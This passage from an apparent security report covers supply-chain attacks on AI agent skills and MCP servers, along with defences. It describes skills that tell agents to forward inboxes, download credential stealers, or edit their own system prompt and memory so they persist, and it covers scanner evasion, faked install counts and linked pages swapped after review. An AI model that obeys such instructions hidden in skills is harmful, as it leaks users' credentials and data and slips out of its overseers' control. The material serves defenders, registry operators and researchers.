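| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the number of successful attacks, but more than half of the blended attacks still worked in Gemini CLI. Pan and colleagues call the drop in completed tasks in Codex slight, but it was 8 of 41 tasks. Runs with SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens on average. The average Codex run took 365 seconds instead of 190 because the agent made new plans after a refusal, while Claude Code tended to stop and became faster.

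Many of the missed attacks needed no extra permission. One email skill told the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address, and its manifest already allowed it to send email. Limiting the permitted recipients might stop that attack, but not one in which a document skill replaced politically sensitive words, because editing documents was that skill's job.

The test also assumed honest manifests. Two researchers wrote them from the clean versions of the skills, before the hostile instructions were added. This resembles an attacker tampering with a good skill after someone has approved its manifest. An author who is hostile from the start would declare the network access the attack needs, and a user or registry would have to notice that the skill has no reason for it.

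The experiment also did not measure how people respond to prompts, because the software automatically approved every declared permission. Pan and colleagues say that real users could only improve the results, since they might refuse some of these requests. But SkillGuard's design also lets users approve undeclared requests, which the experiment blocked, so tired users could make the results worse by approving them.

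Another problem with a manifest is that the access a skill needs depends on the task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that records work sessions and draws a chart of them. The skill also tells the agent to send the report, along with network settings and the user's command history, to someone on the messaging service Telegram. Sending the report might be fine if the user asked to share it, but not if they only wanted to see the chart.

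SkillScope treats a sensitive action as excessive if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. It tests the second condition by running the skill again with the action removed. It found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%), though these skills aren't necessarily malicious.

Wu and colleagues then rewrote skills so that these actions ran only when the task called for them. This reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks in the test. Where the action is a written instruction, the restriction presumably still relies on the model following the new wording. Rewriting is therefore a good way to fix carelessly written skills, but a container is a stronger defence against malicious ones.

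These permissions apply to the version of a skill that the user approved. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) therefore proposes checking, when the skill acts, that its code and everything it depends on still match that version.

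## Controlling updates and removing a bad skill

A passed check covers a skill or server as it was on the day of the check. If the skill, the server or a linked page changes afterwards, the result no longer applies. This is a post-approval change, which security researchers often call a rug pull. Four things can change, and they reach the agent at different times:

| What changes | Who can change it | When the change reaches the agent |
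|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | Whoever controls the repository | At the next update or new installation |
| Its dependencies | Whoever publishes the library | The next time a script installs the library without naming a version |
| A web page that the skill tells the agent to read | The page's owner | The next time the agent opens the page |
| The tool definitions of a remote server | The server's operator | The next time the client requests them |

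An installed skill is a copy on the user's disk, so editing the original has no effect until someone updates the copy. The other three changes can reach the agent without an update. An agent can use the same SKILL.md for months while the libraries and web pages the skill depends on change.

### What pinning, hashing and signing cover

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the contents produces a different hash. Git uses a hash to identify each saved state of a project, called a commit. Pinning a skill to a commit means always installing that exact state. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced a command for this, `gh skill`.

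| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a commit | The skill's own files stay the same, even if the repository changes hands | Libraries without a fixed version, linked pages, remote servers, and a commit that was malicious from the start |
| Hashing tool definitions | Reveals that a tool's description has changed since approval | The server's code and results, descriptions that were hostile from the start, and changes between two checks |
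| Signing a release | Shows whose key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since | A dishonest signer, a stolen key, and anything the files tell the agent to fetch |

Users can also pin a skill to a tag, a label such as v1.2.0. This is weaker because whoever controls the repository can normally move a tag to different files. Publishers on GitHub can prevent that by making their releases immutable. GitHub says that users who pin to such a tag are "fully protected" if someone takes over the repository, but the protection covers only the files in the release, not a library or web page that those files tell the agent to fetch.

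For MCP servers, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a program that hashes tool descriptions and compares the hashes with earlier ones. The program runs only when the user starts it, so it misses a description that changes and changes back between two scans. It would also have missed the postmark-mcp attack, because the line that copied emails was in the server's code, not the tool's description.

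Skills are still rarely signed. The security company HiddenLayer says that skills aren't cryptographically signed, but some tools now support signatures. Stacklok's `thv skill upgrade` command needs explicit permission before it accepts a new signer or a move to a different repository.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious on skills.sh

In August 2026, the security company Zenity reported a campaign on skills.sh, the registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the sequence:

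1. On July 2, the attacker created a GitHub organisation called "getpaperclipai" and copied the whole project there from the real one, "paperclipai".
2. On July 5, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, where one already showed 2,264 installs. Their files were identical to the genuine ones.
3. On July 11, the attacker added the same setup guide in seven places. It contained a command that downloaded and ran a program for stealing credentials.
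4. On August 2, Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. The guide listed its method as the only supported one. The credential-stealing program came from the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace it without editing the skill again. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program checked 127 locations for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar files.

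The family's 1.7 million installs are the combined total for several related skills from one repository and don't represent unique users. Some of the skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, and about six counts of that size add up to 1.7 million. Many of the installs may therefore be the same download of the whole family, counted once per skill.

Pinning would have protected people who installed the skills before July 11 by keeping their clean copies unchanged, but it would not have helped anyone who later installed and pinned the malicious version. The second group was probably much larger. An archived page from July 11 shows 46,600 installs across six of the skills, compared with 1.7 million three weeks later.

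The attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI, the Python registry, that contained similar stealing code. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills remained on skills.sh for three weeks after they turned malicious.

### A linked page that changed after the scan

An attack doesn't require any change to a skill's files, as the security company AIR showed with the harmless skill it got past the scanners in June 2026. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, was presented as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted it to a collection of 156 skills whose repository had about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

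The skill contained no malicious code. Hoppe (2026) found in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that it told the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing and not bother the user with technicalities. These instructions would be reasonable for a new and changing tool, but the documentation link led to stitch-design.ai, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

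At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and the scanners passed the skill. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

AIR counted 26,000 agents from the addresses it received. These are better evidence than an install counter because the script had to run to send an address. But nobody has independently confirmed the number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace.

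Neither a pinned commit nor a valid signature would have stopped this attack, because the skill's files never changed. A reviewer could spot the wrong link by looking up Stitch on Google's own website and comparing the addresses, so Hoppe is too pessimistic in writing that someone who doesn't know Google's address for Stitch has no chance of noticing it. This check only exposes impostors, though, and the owner of a genuine page can also change it or lose control of it to an attacker.

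A safer arrangement is to save the documentation in the skill's folder, where pinning covers it, and block the agent from opening the original page. The saved copy will eventually go out of date. Few skills may need this, since Snyk found that only a small share depend on outside addresses.

### Abandoned repositories that strangers could take over

A skill's files can also change because the repository has a new owner. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that could be taken over through abandoned GitHub accounts. Skills.sh listed 77 of them, from five repositories, and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44, from two other repositories.

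Both marketplaces' command-line tools download skills from GitHub, so they would have delivered the new owner's files. GitHub permanently retires the name of a repository that has reached a certain number of downloads, which leaves less popular repositories exposed. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads.

After registering the old account names, the researchers entered each repository's name in GitHub's form without creating the repository. This showed whether GitHub would allow the name and left the existing links working. They had to register each account by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars, which makes the 121 skills a minimum.

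Pinning a skill to a full commit hash protects existing users if someone else takes over its old address, because the new owner can't put different files under the same hash. People who install the skill for the first time from that address don't have this protection.

### An update procedure

An organisation can treat each update as a small new installation.

1. Record what is installed. The list should include each skill's source, commit, hash and installation date, along with its dependencies and the outside addresses it uses. The command-line tool for skills.sh already records some of this in a file, according to its documentation on Mintlify. The file won't include skills that people copied by hand, so it's worth searching the disk for every SKILL.md.
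2. Compare the contents, not just the version numbers. In *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), some ClawHub skills with many versions turned out to have repeated releases without any real change. The `--dry-run` option in GitHub's *gh skill update* lists the available updates without installing them. For remote servers and linked pages, someone has to compare the current text with a saved copy.
3. Repeat the security checks and quality tests on what changed. A reviewer should look first for new files, commands, web addresses and dependencies, then read the new lines together with the old ones, because a harmless-looking reference may lead to a harmful file.
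4. Release the update to a few machines first, with monitoring and no valuable credentials.

The changes to a skill are usually short enough to read. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and counted 143,196 added lines, about 55 per skill. In the Paperclip clone, comparing versions would have shown a new setup guide with a command to download and run a program.

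The first three steps need some care with the tools. If the user doesn't name a version, GitHub's *gh skill install* takes the latest tagged release or, if there is none, the newest files in the main branch. Two colleagues who run the same command a week apart may get different versions of a skill. The skills.sh tool can't track hashes for skills from Git sites other than GitHub, according to its troubleshooting page on Mintlify.

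`gh skill update` also compares the online version with a hash that it recorded at installation. If a script edits the installed copy, the recorded hash stays the same and the comparison won't reveal the edit. To catch such edits, an organisation has to compute fresh hashes itself and compare them with original hashes stored where the agent can't change them. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes requiring a person's approval before an agent edits a loaded skill, and verifying the edited version again before the next session.

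A trial on a few machines finds common faults more reliably than rare attacks. Suppose a harmful step runs on 5% of machines in a given week, perhaps because only a certain task triggers it. With 10 test machines, the chance of seeing it at least once that week is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. With 50 machines, it is about 92%.

### What pinning costs

Pinning a skill or tool to one version blocks security fixes as well as harmful updates. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept out the version that copied emails. But a user who pinned mcp-remote to a version before 0.1.16 would still have the flaw that lets a hostile server run commands on their computer. GitHub's update command skips pinned skills and displays a notice, leaving the user to decide whether to update.

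Holding back updates also means missing improvements. Wang and colleagues found that 55% of revisions changed a rule or procedure. In single answers from 16 models, adding a rule to a skill raised the share of answers that followed the rule by 41 percentage points on average. When agents carried out whole tasks, the correctness of the final result rose by only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers designed every request to need the new rule, so the benefit in everyday use is probably smaller.

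Many skills have no updates to install. Wang and colleagues found more than one version of only 40% of the skills they sampled. The true share could be higher, because they counted a skill as unrevised when they couldn't copy its repository in time. An unedited skill can still go out of date, for example when an online service it describes changes its login procedure.

A user can repair a stale pinned skill instead of accepting the author's whole update. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tested repairs by a language model. The model fixed 78% of the skills in one round when given details of what had changed, but only 10% when told only that the skill was stale. For simple substitutions, a repair passed if the new value appeared and the old one didn't, which doesn't prove that the skill works.

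Another compromise is to wait some days before accepting an update, in the hope that someone else finds the problem first. Waiting one day would have been enough to avoid the two malicious PyPI packages, but even two weeks would not have been enough for the Paperclip skills. Waiting also delays security fixes, so an organisation needs a faster route for those, where someone reads the changes and installs the fix the same day.

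Pinning with regular reviews is a better default than automatic updates for skills that can reach private data or run commands. But pinning a skill and never reviewing it may be worse than automatic updates, especially if the publisher is trustworthy and fixes flaws quickly.

### Responding to a bad skill

Zenity Labs advises treating an agent and its computer as compromised if the malicious program ran. If the skill was only installed, someone should investigate, and replace the credentials the skill could access unless they can rule out that the program ran.

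The user should first stop the agent and disconnect the computer from the network, but not erase anything yet, because the logs may show what the program read and where it sent the data. The Paperclip attack deleted its program after running it, so not finding it on the disk proves little. A company's network logs are more useful, since they may show contact with the attacker's server. Zenity also lists traces on the disk, but one of them is a file called `.tsbuildinfo`, a name that ordinary programming tools also use, so it counts as evidence only alongside other signs.

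The next step is to cancel and replace the credentials from a different computer, so that the attacker can't steal the new ones too. Deleting the skill doesn't stop the attacker from using a key they have already copied. The most urgent credentials are those that give access to other credentials or let someone publish software, such as keys for cloud services, GitHub and package registries.

After that, someone has to look for persistence, anything that lets the attack continue or return after the skill is gone. On an ordinary computer, this might be a program that starts automatically. An agent has other places to check, including its standing instructions, memory files, hooks and remaining skills. Zenity (2026) found one skill that told the agent to edit its system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if it was deleted. Another skill uninstalled Claude's own tool for creating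 skills and replaced it without telling the user.

*Weaponizing autonomy*, from the antivirus brand ThreatDown, warns that instructions planted in an agent's MEMORY.md file can survive the removal of the skill, so someone should read that file by hand. Reinstalling a clean version of the skill isn't enough either, because GitHub's `--force` option restores the original files but leaves any extra files in the folder. If the malicious program ran with the user's full access, rebuilding the computer is safer than trying to find every change. The installation date in the inventory shows which backups are old enough to trust.

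The last step is to remove every copy of the skill, including any in other agents' folders, shared projects and backups. Searching for one name or hash can miss some copies, so it helps to search for the attacker's web addresses and account names as well. Zenity lists three versions of the malicious setup guide, each with a different hash. In the ClawHavoc period, ClawHub removed a malicious skill called "clawhub" on February 3, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a variant called "clawdhub1" was still active and had nearly 100 installs.

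### Why removal from a registry leaves copies behind

As with postmark-mcp, removing a skill from its registry stops new installations but leaves existing copies working. After the Paperclip takedown, The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* noted that anyone who had installed one of the skills still had to delete it by hand. Zenity Labs warned that copies might remain in other repositories and catalogues, where new users could install them.

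By contrast, the operator of a remote MCP server can repair it or switch it off for everyone at once, as Asana did. But shutting down a server doesn't recover data it has already received or revoke the account access that users granted it.

On September 23, 2026, three months after AIR published its report, Hoppe found the demonstration skill still public in the repository that had accepted it. The skill's instructions still send agents to the same outside page, so what the skill does to anyone who installs it depends on whoever controls that page.

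## Running a skill registry

A registry's operator can keep a harmful skill from everyone who hasn't installed it yet, while deleting it from a computer protects only one user. The operator decides who may publish, which files to accept, what to check, what to show users, and how to handle complaints and removals. ClawHub has changed its approach to most of these since the ClawHavoc campaign of February 2026.

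### Who may publish

In early February, ClawHub required only that publishers have a GitHub account at least a week old. This does little to stop attackers who register accounts in advance. VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to a single account, so a cap on uploads from new accounts might have slowed the campaign more. A guide that a user posted on ClawHub mentions an error for accounts less than 14 days old, but OpenClaw's *Publishing*, the official instructions from November 2026, gives no minimum age.

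ClawHub's current rules focus on names. It checks that a publisher has the right to publish under the chosen owner's name. Plugin names can include the owner, and only people with access to the "@openclaw" account can publish a plugin whose name begins with "@openclaw/". A company whose name is already taken can submit public proof and ask staff to review the case. ClawHub also stops authors from labelling their skills with topics such as "verified", "official" or "trusted", which users could mistake for an endorsement.

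Name checks prevent someone from publishing under another owner's exact name, but not under a similar one. The attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills used "getpaperclipai" instead of "paperclipai", which such a check would have accepted as a separate owner.

ClawHub has also reduced the need for stored publishing credentials, but only for some plugin releases. After a plugin's first release, its publisher can name a GitHub repository and an automated workflow in it. ClawHub then accepts releases without a stored token if someone starts that workflow manually. Releases triggered by a new version tag still need a stored token, which an attacker could steal, and the standard workflow for skills still uses one. Anyone who takes over the repository can also publish.

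### Which files to accept

ClawHub now accepts all regular files, up to a total of 50 MB per skill, according to OpenClaw's *Skill format*. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation limited skills to text-based files, including scripts.

The text-only rule would have excluded the compiled programs in the TrojanPony skills, but it would not have stopped ClawHavoc, which needed only text. It also excluded harmless files that many skills need, such as images and office templates.

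ClawHub has since banned one type of file again. It rejects any skill that contains Python bytecode, a compiled form of Python code, because its scanner A.I.G can't inspect it. The ban will last until Tencent, the Chinese company that makes A.I.G, releases a fix. Other registries could likewise accept a file type only if at least one of their scanners can examine it, because sending every file to the scanners, as ClawHub does, isn't enough if a scanner can't analyze what it receives.

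### What to check before listing

Under the first scanning system, introduced in February with VirusTotal, ClawHub approved harmless skills automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones, The Decoder reported. It also rescanned every active skill daily.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs, and another had its file size inflated beyond the scanners' limits. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

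ClawHub now keeps each new release out of search, installation and download until its checks finish. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, the release stays unpublished. A skill should therefore no longer get listed because an oversized file crashed a scanner. The rule doesn't help if a scanner reads only the beginning of a file and reports that it found nothing.

The list of scanners has changed too. In July, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed NVIDIA's SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own risk analysis. The November version lists A.I.G instead of VirusTotal. OpenClaw doesn't explain the change, and VirusTotal may still run in the background. If it doesn't, ClawHub has lost the scanner that flagged most of the skills ClawHub judged malicious in May, while also accepting more kinds of files that could carry malware.

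It's also unclear whether the daily rescans of skills continue. *Publishing* describes a nightly scan only for plugins, which reports problems but never blocks a release. Rescans are useful even when a skill's files stay the same, because security companies learn about new malware and linked pages can change.

Some of ClawHub's rules ban a method of installation whether or not a scanner detects the malware. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits disguised installation commands and commands that download and immediately run a script without a clear way to review it. ClawHavoc's instructions for Mac users would break that rule. A moderator can therefore remove such a skill without proving what the downloaded program does, which matters when the attacker can replace the program at any time.

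### What to show users

ClawHub gives each skill an audit status and a risk level. The status is advice on what to do, such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious". The risk level reflects how much power the skill has when it works as intended. A skill that publishes posts to a user's account might have a medium risk level and the status "Review", even though nothing suggests that its author is dishonest.

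This is clearer than a single score because users can decide whether the power is worth having. For example, the audit of a set of skills for maintaining ClawHub describes their powerful commands as disclosed and consistent with their purpose. It recommends installing the skills only if the user is comfortable giving an agent a maintainer's access.

On skills.sh, a short label can hide an audit's findings. In March 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *clawhub* (2026) gave a skill for using ClawHub a "Pass" and a risk level of "safe". The same audit noted that the skill downloads outside content, runs commands and could expose the agent to prompt injection. All of that may be normal for a skill that installs other skills, but a user who reads only "safe" won't know about it.

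How well warnings protect users also depends on the installer. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the installer refuses malicious skills from the community. For a skill marked "Review", it prints a link to the audit and continues without waiting for an answer, so a user may read the findings only after the skill is installed. The installer skips this check for official publishers, so if an attacker took over an official account, users would depend on the checks before publication.

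A skill card is a document that describes a skill and the evidence about its safety. Koc and colleagues compare it to the model cards that AI developers publish to explain what a model is for and where its limits lie. ClawHub generates the card itself, along with its combined verdict on the skill. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* from June describes a verification command that succeeds only if three conditions hold:

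- the chosen version has a card
- moderators haven't blocked it as malware
- the combined verdict is clean.

The card gives users more context than the verdict alone, but it isn't independent evidence. If the scanners miss an attack, the card will probably miss it too.

In mid-2026, Koc and colleagues described digital signing as a proposed last step that ClawHub had not yet implemented. ClawHub still doesn't seem to use it for skills, since the November instructions include no signing step for publishers and no signature check for installers. The verification command gets its verdict from ClawHub's server, so someone who took control of that server could alter both a skill and the verdict on it. Signatures from publishers would let a user's computer detect the altered skill if the computer already had the right key.

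### Install counts and rankings

Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, showed how easily someone can fake a skill's popularity. It tested a prominent marketplace that it doesn't name. The marketplace added one to a skill's install count whenever its server received a certain web request. It didn't require a login, limit the number of requests or check that anyone had installed the skill. Orca used this in an experiment:

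1. The researchers submitted a harmless skill, which passed the marketplace's security scan.
2. Straight after the scan, they added malicious instructions to the skill's repository.
3. They raised the install count to several thousand with false requests, which made the skill look popular on the homepage.
4. Real users installed the altered skill while its listing still showed the clean scan result.

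The skill sent Orca the network address and name of each computer it ran on, so Orca knows that the attack reached real machines, but it doesn't say how many. Orca also didn't publish a similar skill without the false installs, so the experiment can't show how many people installed the skill because of the inflated count.

Faking installs carries some risk for an attacker. The marketplace scanned each skill at the start and again when it passed a popularity threshold, so the fake installs could have triggered the second scan. This may be how the marketplace eventually caught Orca's skill, though Orca doesn't explain how it was caught.

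Install counts can also be too low. Another of Orca's skills had the agent install a second, malicious skill with usage reporting switched off, so the install count did not include it. The second skill had the same name as a popular one from the marketplace's operator and replaced it without a warning.

Orca recommends counting an install only if it comes with a signed token from a real installation, and limiting how many requests the counter accepts. This would make installs harder to fake, but an attacker could still install the same skill repeatedly on rented computers. ClawHub's rules forbid repeated self-installs, fake accounts and paid engagement, but the operator still has to detect them.

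An operator can also cap the effect of popularity on search results, as ClawHub does. ClawHub's "trending" list is easier to manipulate because it ranks skills by installs over the past seven days. A burst of fake installs could put a new skill above one that has gained users steadily for months. OpenClaw's command-line tool shows this list whenever a user searches without a query.

### Reports and appeals

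ClawHub's first system for user reports was fast but easy to abuse. The Hacker News wrote that each user could have up to 20 active reports, and that ClawHub automatically hid any skill with reports from more than three users. Four people, or one person with four accounts, could therefore have hidden 20 legitimate skills.

By June, reports went to a queue for moderators. A moderator has to write a note when confirming or dismissing a report, and can hide the skill in the same step. OpenClaw's current *Moderation and Account Safety* rules don't mention automatic hiding after a set number of reports. Under these rules, ClawHub may act against accounts that abuse reporting. Human review protects honest authors, but a malicious skill may stay up until a moderator reaches it.

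ClawHub doesn't accept reports about security flaws in the code of third-party skills. It tells users to contact the author, since it doesn't maintain that code. This is reasonable when the author responds, but a careless or absent author may leave a dangerous flaw unfixed, and users may see no warning on the listing.

ClawHub automates some enforcement against publishers. It checks daily for signs of abuse, and a strong enough signal can trigger a warning. If the signal persists past the warning's deadline, ClawHub may ban the account without a human decision. Banned users can appeal.

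A publisher whose skill ClawHub has blocked can download the stored scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. In May, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* also described a command for requesting a new scan of a skill the publisher believed ClawHub had wrongly flagged. Honest authors need the scan results because false alarms are common, but the results also help attackers, who can see what triggered the alarm and try different wording. ClawHub hides the detailed evidence from the public, but a malicious publisher can still get it for their own skill.

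### How removals reach people who installed the skill

OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains that when ClawHub blocks a skill, users may no longer be able to find or install it. Copies already on users' computers stay there. *Moderation and Account Safety* mentions emails to publishers about malicious versions, but no notice to the people who installed them. To remove the skill, those users have to run a command that deletes its folder.

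To check installed skills for problems, a program can send ClawHub the names and versions of up to 100 of them and receive the current verdict on each. OpenClaw designed this lookup for programs such as its own control panel. A daily check would find a new verdict within a day, but users whose software never checks might not hear about it.

Deleting a malicious skill completely could make the lookup less useful. If the lookup can't find a version, it returns "fail" with the reason "version not found", which a user might mistake for a technical problem with the registry. A permanent record marking the deleted version as malicious would be clearer.

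Emailing everyone who installed a skill would reach people more directly, but it requires a record of who they are, and ClawHub allows downloads without an account. The lookup also reduces privacy, because each request reveals to the registry which skills are on a user's computer.

### Lessons from earlier registries

Koc and colleagues summarise research on several older kinds of registry, and some of the same weaknesses appear in skill registries. One study, by Lentzsch and colleagues, examined 90,194 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and found weak vetting, incomplete disclosure of permissions and almost no limits on names. After a skill was approved, developers could also change the part of it that ran on their own servers. ClawHub stores each release of a skill as a version whose files can't change, but any outside service that the skill uses still can.

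Reviewing every submission doesn't remove every risk. OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin before publication, yet researchers still raised privacy and safety concerns. They traced these concerns to two features that skills share with plugins, namely outside authors and the model's reliance on descriptions in ordinary language.

Many browser extensions that broke store rules resembled ones the stores had already vetted, and some stayed available after researchers found them. A registry operator can therefore compare each upload with the skills it has already examined, including those it removed. ClawHub prohibits publishers from repeatedly uploading removed content without fixing it.

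Research on npm found that the system as a whole was fragile because packages depend on other packages, which have their own dependencies. ClawHub lets authors list the packages a skill needs, but the example in its instructions doesn't specify a package version. If authors copy that example, users may receive different code from what ClawHub checked.

Malicious packages in PyPI, the Python registry, remained available through mirrors (copies of a registry that other people run) even after researchers had discovered the packages. ClawHub allows other directories to list its skills and asks them not to copy hidden or blocked ones, but ClawHub can't make every directory delete a copy it already has.

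### OWASP's lists and compliance

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software security risks, has published a top ten for agent skills and another for MCP. An operator has to turn these lists into rules and checks. ClawHub's risk analysis uses the skills list to look for dangers such as prompt injection, exposed credentials, poisoned memory and agents with too much freedom to act. The MCP list includes poisoned tool definitions, exposed access tokens and servers that an organisation hasn't approved. An operator could respond by scanning tool definitions, issuing narrower tokens and keeping an inventory of servers.

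Neither OpenClaw's account of its audits nor the study by Koc and colleagues gives a rate of compliance with the list. The study measures how often scanners agree. A compliance study would need a measure for each risk, such as the share of skills that use a password or key without declaring it. It should also cover the operator's own work, for instance by measuring the time between the first report of a malicious skill and its removal.

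### Open and curated registries

ClawHub and skills.sh are both open to almost anyone, but ClawHub mostly hosts files while skills.sh points to other people's repositories. In a curated collection, maintainers choose each skill.

| | ClawHub | skills.sh | Curated collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can add a skill | Any publisher in good standing | Anyone with a public repository | The maintainers |
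| When a changed skill reaches new users | After the new version passes the checks | When the repository changes | After the maintainers accept the change |
| What the operator can remove | The listing and its own copy | The listing | The skill and its own copy |

A skills.sh listing, such as *ClawHub Skill Manager* (2026), shows the skill's install count, the date it first appeared and any security audits. These audits may describe an older version of the repository. OpenClaw's installer avoids part of this problem when a user installs a skill listed on skills.sh. It downloads one exact commit from GitHub, labels the skill "Not scanned by ClawHub" and keeps that label through later updates.

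Open registries let someone unknown to any maintainer publish a skill for a little-used program, and people can use it the same day. Careful human review would be slow at ClawHub's scale. People were publishing 500 skills a day there in February. If each review took 15 minutes, an assumption for illustration, checking them all would take 125 hours a day, or about 16 full-time reviewers. A small collection would leave out many useful skills, and its maintainers might favour authors they already know.

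In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security company Trail of Bits argues for curated skill collections. It strongly discourages organisations from using ClawHub, skills.sh or similar marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings. It recommends that they know where their skills come from, pin each one to a specific version and control who can add or update them. It also advises against letting an automated scanner decide which skills to trust. Trail of Bits has an interest in this advice because it maintains a curated collection, but the large number of attacks that scanners miss supports it.

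A curator can also leave out every doubtful skill without having to prove it's malicious. An open registry that did the same would shut out many honest authors.

Curated collections still depend on careful maintainers. One collection's maintainers accepted AIR's demonstration skill despite its misleading documentation link. Maintainers also have to review updates, or users will be left with old versions and unfixed flaws.

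A curated collection is the better choice for an agent that can reach private code or customer data. An open registry's wider selection may be worth the extra risk for someone trying out skills in a sandbox with no valuable credentials. An organisation can also make its own selection of skills from an open registry. OpenClaw's installer supports an installation policy that can allow a skill, warn about it or block it. A user can accept a warning and continue, but neither of the installer's override options overrides a block.

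## What a tool protocol should specify, judged by the record of the Model Context Protocol

A registry can check a skill's signature or permission list only if the skill format defines one, and that is up to the people who write the standard. MCP has gone through five versions since November 2024, so its history shows which security rules its maintainers left out at first and later found they needed. The Agent Skills standard is about a year younger and has adopted few of those rules.

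### What MCP required at launch

The first specification of the Model Context Protocol warned that tools amount to arbitrary code execution. It required hosts to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool or giving a server any of the user's data. It also stated that the protocol itself can't enforce these requirements.

A host that called tools without asking for consent could still claim to conform to the specification. The specification gives words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" a binding meaning only when they are in capitals, and the consent rules use a lower-case "must". The only capitalised keyword in that part of the text is a "SHOULD", which recommends that developers build consent screens and access controls.

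Anthropic also left login out of the core specification and allowed clients and servers to negotiate their own methods. This was a serious gap for remote servers, which must identify the caller and check what that person may see.

### What the revisions changed

| Version | Main security changes |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | An optional system for login and permissions, and labels that describe what a tool does |
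| June 2025 | Clients must name the server they want a token for |
| November 2025 | Clients can request extra permissions as they need them |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service sent a reply, and the protocol no longer has sessions |

The Model Context Protocol's March 2025 change log lists a new login system based on OAuth 2.1. According to the June 2025 change log, the purpose of naming the server is to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

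Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions, which let servers link a client's requests. Each request now stands alone, and a server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. Akamai, which sells security services, says this removes the risk of attackers hijacking a protocol session but makes developers responsible for protecting the stored data. If a server accepts the identifier as proof of identity, anyone who obtains it can open the basket. Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers from accepting it this way and recommends tying each identifier to a verified user.

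New rules also take time to reach users. In January 2026, two months after the November version came out, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) said the June version was more widely implemented. The maintainers now keep an outdated feature for at least twelve months before removing it, which gives developers time to adapt but also leaves old weaknesses in place longer.

The current version still leaves a lot to implementers. Authorization is optional. The protocol only recommends human approval of tool calls and sandboxes for local servers, and it doesn't require a check for changed tool definitions.

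### How a client gets access to a remote server

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the current procedure. Suppose an agent needs to read a file through a remote server at mcp.example.com. A separate login service, which the specification calls an authorization server, asks the user for permission.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about itself. It should also name the permission needed, such as `files:read`.
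2. The client fetches the document, which identifies the login service. It then fetches the login service's own description and records the service's identifier.
3. The client identifies itself to the login service, either with an ID it already has or with a web address where the service can read a description of the client.
4. The client creates a secret and opens the login page in the user's browser. The request contains a value computed from the secret, the permissions the client wants and the address of the MCP server.
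5. The user logs in and approves. The login service sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
6. The client checks that the reply came from the login service it recorded. It sends the code and the secret to that service and receives an access token.
7. The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid and meant for it, then returns the file.

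Someone who intercepts the temporary code can't exchange it without the secret. The identity check in step 6 addresses a different attack, in which a hostile login service gets the client to send it a code from an honest one. The check doesn't cover every login service, because services are only advised to include their identifier in the reply, and the client continues if a service neither includes it nor claims to support doing so.

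If the agent later tries to change the file, the server can refuse again and name the extra permission, `files:write`, which the client then asks the user to grant. This keeps the first token narrow, but only if the server names its permissions precisely. If the server names no permissions in its first refusal, the client requests every permission the server has listed, so careless server configuration can result in very broad tokens.

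### Why a token must name its server

A hostile server could claim to use the login service of the user's employer. The user would see the employer's genuine login page and might approve. If the resulting token worked on all the employer's servers, the client would be giving the hostile server access to the employer's documents.

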